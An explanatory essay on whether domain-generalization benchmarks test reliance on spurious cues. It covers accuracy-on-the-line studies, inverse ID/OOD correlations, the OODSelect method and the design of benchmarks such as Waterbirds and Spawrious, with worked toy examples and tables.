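The main evidence that cues rarely do harm comes from comparing many models on the same pair of datasets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured each model's accuracy on data like its training data (in-distribution) and on shifted data (out-of-distribution). Models that did better in-distribution also did better out-of-distribution. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other on axes that stretch differences near 0% and 100%, the points lie close to a straight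 line. This held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, and across architectures, settings, training set sizes and training times. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals.

If models gained in-distribution accuracy by using cues that fail elsewhere, some of the more accurate models should do worse on the shifted data. But the same line would appear if the shifts were too mild to make the cues misleading. FMoW, the satellite dataset, has such a shift. Lynch and colleagues note that its classes are distributed differently in African and non-African regions. But its test images differ from the training images mainly in being taken several years later, and they do not reverse the link between region and class.

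### A shift that leaves the cue useful

An invented example shows how mild a shift can be. A classifier can make out the animal in 70% of its pictures of cows and camels and gets all of those right. The other 30% are too dark, whatever the animal or the ground. If the classifier guesses on the dark pictures, it scores 70 + 15 = 85%. If it goes by the ground there, it scores

70% + 30% × p

where p is the share of pictures whose ground fits the animal. A more reckless classifier, which always goes by the ground, scores p.

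| Pictures whose ground fits the animal | Guesses when the animal is unclear | Uses the ground when the animal is unclear | Always uses the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (training) | 85% | 98.5% | 95% |
| 80% | 85% | 94% | 80% |
| 50% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| 5% | 85% | 71.5% | 5% |

When p falls from 95% to 80%, counterexamples become four times as common and the second classifier loses 4.5 points. It is still 9 points more accurate than the classifier that ignores the ground, though a researcher might blame the ground for the loss. Using the cue this way lowers accuracy only when p is below 50%. The reckless classifier does worse than the one that ignores the ground once p is below 85%, so how far the link has to weaken before the cue hurts accuracy depends on how a classifier uses it.

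Suppose many classifiers use the ground in different shares of the dark pictures, from none to all. Those that use it more do better on training-like data. When p is 80%, they also do better on the test, so plotting test performance against performance on training-like data gives a rising line, even though the cue is less reliable in the test than in training. At 50% the line is flat, and at 5% it falls.

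### The argument that many benchmarks are misspecified

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue from this kind of reasoning that many benchmarks cannot measure what people use them for. The argument has these steps:

1. Using a spurious cue raises accuracy on data like the training data.
2. A test of robustness to the cue must give a better score to a classifier that ignores it than to one that uses it.
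3. This requires the link between cue and class to reverse in the test, or to weaken enough.
4. When it does, in-distribution gains that come from the cue become losses in the test, so there should be no strong positive line.
5. Most popular benchmarks have a strong positive line.
6. Most of them are therefore misspecified as tests of robustness to spurious correlations.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper from the same group, includes the condition in step 3. It requires the non-causal correlations to be reversed or to have a "sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio". If the argument is right, a model that uses every correlation in the training data can do well on most of these tests, so ERM's success on DomainBed is not evidence that cues are harmless.

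The ICLR 2026 version, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reports an audit in which most of the leading datasets still showed accuracy on the line and only a few were well specified. It recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation in the real world. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) says the group also found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a collection of 2 million comments from news sites. But even when a dataset contains a cue, a given test may not penalise reliance on it. A later study found a correlation of 0.98 between in-distribution and test accuracy on one split of these comments.

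Step 4 seems the weakest, because models differ in more than their use of the cue. Suppose a better classifier recognises the animal in 90% of the pictures and uses the ground for the rest. It scores 99.5% in training and 90.5% when p is 5%, while the first classifier in the table scores 85% on both. The better classifier scores higher on both datasets even though the test penalises its use of the ground, since guessing on the remaining pictures would have given it 95%. If models differ mainly in how well they recognise animals, a strong positive line can appear on a well-specified test.

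A negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not prove that the data contain a spurious cue. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to produce one. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, warns more generally that a cue can correlate with the class in training without the model using it, and that a model can use the cue without failing the test.

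A more direct check is to measure reliance on a known cue and compare it with the out-of-distribution score. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) did this for models that answer questions about texts. The datasets they compared differed vastly in how well they estimated robustness to known shortcuts, so being out-of-distribution is little evidence that a dataset tests cue use well.

### Inverse correlations that earlier studies missed

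On some familiar datasets, accuracy on new data does fall as accuracy on familiar data rises when researchers compare more similar models. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ERM models. For most of the ten networks, longer retraining raised accuracy slightly on the training hospitals and lowered it on the new one.

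The range of in-distribution accuracies was narrow, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty that pushes them to rely on different features from one another. These classifiers showed the trade-off much more clearly: as in-distribution accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell. When the researchers pooled all ten starting points and kept only models trained for ten passes, the falling pattern disappeared. The remaining models formed a vertical band on the plot, with similar in-distribution accuracy but widely varying accuracy at the new hospital. A study that samples models this way would miss the trade-off.

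Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. If the model that does best on the new data is not the best on in-distribution data, choosing settings by in-distribution accuracy will miss it, as also happened with Colored MNIST. They do not claim that such cases are the norm, and they say that shifts as severe as swapping backgrounds between classes may be rare.

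### OODSelect: searching a test set for a falling line

A test set can also contain some pictures on which the cue helps and others on which it misleads, and the average may hide the second kind. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to search for such pictures. It takes a large collection of trained models and records which test examples each one gets right. It then gives each example j a selection weight s_j between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that

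minimise: corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ × (S − sum of all s_j)²

The correlation is computed across models. S is the number of examples to select, and λ sets the penalty for selecting more or fewer than S. The search varies which test examples are selected, while the models and their in-distribution scores stay fixed.

They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, from old networks such as AlexNet to vision transformers, and from BERT to GPT-2 for text. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset they list with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, and two comparison subsets of the same size.

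| Test data | Full set | Correlation, full set | Selected subset | Correlation, selected | Correlation, random | Correlation, most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| VLCS, objects in photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
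| Tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Wildlife at a new camera | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| PACS, objects in sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

For the X-rays, a plot in the same paper gives correlations of 0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for the 55,000 selected images, while the detailed results give 0.85 and −0.46. The difference does not affect the main point, since the correlation is −0.83 for a smaller selection of 50,000 images.

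PACS is at the other extreme, with only 6% of the sketches selectable at a correlation as low as −0.30. Even that result depends on a few unusual models. Rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, is +0.35 for the same sketches and +0.28 for the 60,000 tissue images from hospital 5. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that rank correlation leaves their conclusions unchanged, which is fair for the X-rays and the comments but not for these two subsets.

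### Could the search produce these subsets by chance?

An optimiser selecting from tens of thousands of examples might find a negative correlation in pure noise. To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the examples using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20% and computed the correlations on the last 20%. A subset that only fitted chance patterns in the first group of models should not give a negative correlation in the last. Similar networks might share these patterns, so they also tried using separate families of architectures for selection and testing. On the X-rays, this changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion.

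The random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, which rules out subset size as the cause. The subsets of most misclassified examples check whether OODSelect just finds hard or mislabelled pictures. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* gives this concern as the reason for separating those examples out. In small subsets, their correlation was mostly near zero but sometimes moderately negative, reaching −0.51 for 500 tissue images from hospital 5, so this control is less clear-cut than the random one.

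Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the larger effects, but the controls do not show that a spurious cue causes them. The X-ray collections also differ in their annotation guidelines. If the new hospital labels borderline cases differently, a model that has learned the old guidelines well will get more of those cases wrong, and held-out models will show the same pattern. A cue is not always apparent in the selected pictures either. The wildlife subset includes partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, which may simply be unfamiliar. In the X-rays, one group of pleural conditions is somewhat more common in the selection than in the full set (68% against 61%), which is worth investigating but does not explain the effect.

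The size of a subset also overstates how many examples mislead the models. Suppose two models are tested on 100 pictures, and both get the same 60 right. On another 30, the better model gets 28 right and the weaker one 10. On the last 10, the better model gets 3 right and the weaker one 8. The better model gets 91 right in total and the weaker one 78. Without the group of 30, the totals are 63 and 68. The weaker model therefore does better on a subset containing 70% of the test set, although only ten pictures give it the advantage. The 55,000 X-rays may likewise include many that nearly every model classifies correctly. They are evidence that the average hides a failure, but not that a cue misleads models on 77% of the images.

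Large vision-language models that had no specific training on these datasets showed no falling line on the selected images, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tissue images. This makes wrong labels a less likely explanation, since they should affect any good model. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution that the result does not show these models are robust, because both sets of images may be new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

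### Applying the conditions to the three designs

In a designed benchmark, the class-by-cue table shows the shift directly, so there is no need to infer it from a line. If a classifier uses the cue only when it cannot make out the core feature, the cue helps as long as it is more accurate than guessing. In a one-to-one design with four equally common breeds, the background therefore helps if it matches the breed in more than 25% of the test pictures. In a many-to-many design, where the background only narrows the choice to two breeds, it has to match in more than 50%.

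| Design | Test pictures where the cue fits the class or pair | Cue stops helping at |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, full table | 50% | 50% |
| Colored MNIST, one-to-one | 10% | 50% |
| Spawrious one-to-one, Easy and Hard | 0% | 25% |
| Spawrious many-to-many | 0% | 50% |

The test data in both halves of Spawrious and in Colored MNIST clearly penalise reliance on the cue. A milder test would have to weaken the link between class and cue further in a one-to-one design than in a many-to-many design. If half the test backgrounds still matched their classes as in training, careful use of the background would help in a one-to-one design but neither help nor hurt in a many-to-many design.

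The average score on Waterbirds is exactly at the break-even point, so it penalises a classifier that lets the background override the bird, but not one that uses the background only when the bird is unclear. Worst-group accuracy penalises both, because when a classifier does worst on a group in which the background misleads, only that group counts towards the score. The choice of score matters even more on CelebA, whose test set keeps the link between gender and hair colour. K, the measure from Bell and colleagues, uses only the worst group, so it cannot detect a problem with the average. The SpuCoAnimals test data only partly penalise reliance on the background, because a classifier can still use it to tell birds from dogs.

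A benchmark can meet the conditions without test accuracy falling as in-distribution accuracy rises. On Spawrious, all methods were nearly perfect on in-distribution data, but their test accuracy varied widely. Plotting test accuracy against in-distribution accuracy should therefore give a nearly vertical band of points, as it does for the pooled Camelyon17 models. In-distribution accuracy then predicts neither higher nor lower robustness.

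### Does complete reversal exaggerate the harm?

When the test data completely reverse the link between class and cue, any use of the cue lowers accuracy, which helps detect reliance. But such a test is a poor estimate of how much accuracy reliance loses in ordinary use, where the link is more likely to weaken than to reverse. In the cow and camel example, ignoring the ground gains 13.5 points when the ground fits 5% of the animals but loses 9 when it fits 80%. Someone who chose a classifier by the reversed test would pick the worse one for the milder shift. Real algorithms involve a similar trade-off. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO's average accuracy was below ERM's, so ERM is the better choice if future pictures keep the training proportions.

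The reversal does occur for some people, though, even if it is rare overall. Stanford HAI describes a dataset of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, a device doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube may do well on average, because many patients in the test data have also been treated. But patients who still need a diagnosis don't have a tube for this condition, so the model would classify the sick ones as healthy. A test without the cue therefore matches the intended use better than a representative sample of X-rays does.

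The difficulty of a reversal also depends on whether training includes a similar one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a training environment to Colored MNIST. Adding one with the usual link between colour and label did not help much, but adding one with the link reversed brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy. The original benchmark is therefore harsher than one whose training data include a reversal, because it tests algorithms on a reversal they have not seen.

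Another drawback of reversal is that the cue still predicts the class in the test, but with the opposite meaning. On Colored MNIST, a rule that predicts the opposite of the label each colour usually had in training scores 90%, more than a classifier that recognises every digit. In the Spawrious one-to-one Easy test, each background identifies a single breed. An algorithm tuned on such a test could score well by learning the new link instead of ignoring the cue.

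A balanced test with separate scores avoids this, and it allows a user to choose how severe a shift to assume. If the cue fits the class in a share p of future pictures, the expected accuracy is

p × accuracy where the cue fits + (1 − p) × accuracy where it misleads

provided that the pictures are otherwise similar. The classifier that uses the ground for unclear animals gets 100% right where the ground fits and 70% where it misleads, which gives 94% at p = 80% and 71.5% at p = 5%. Waterbirds already allows this calculation. Spawrious could too, if a tester held back some pictures of each breed in each location from training.
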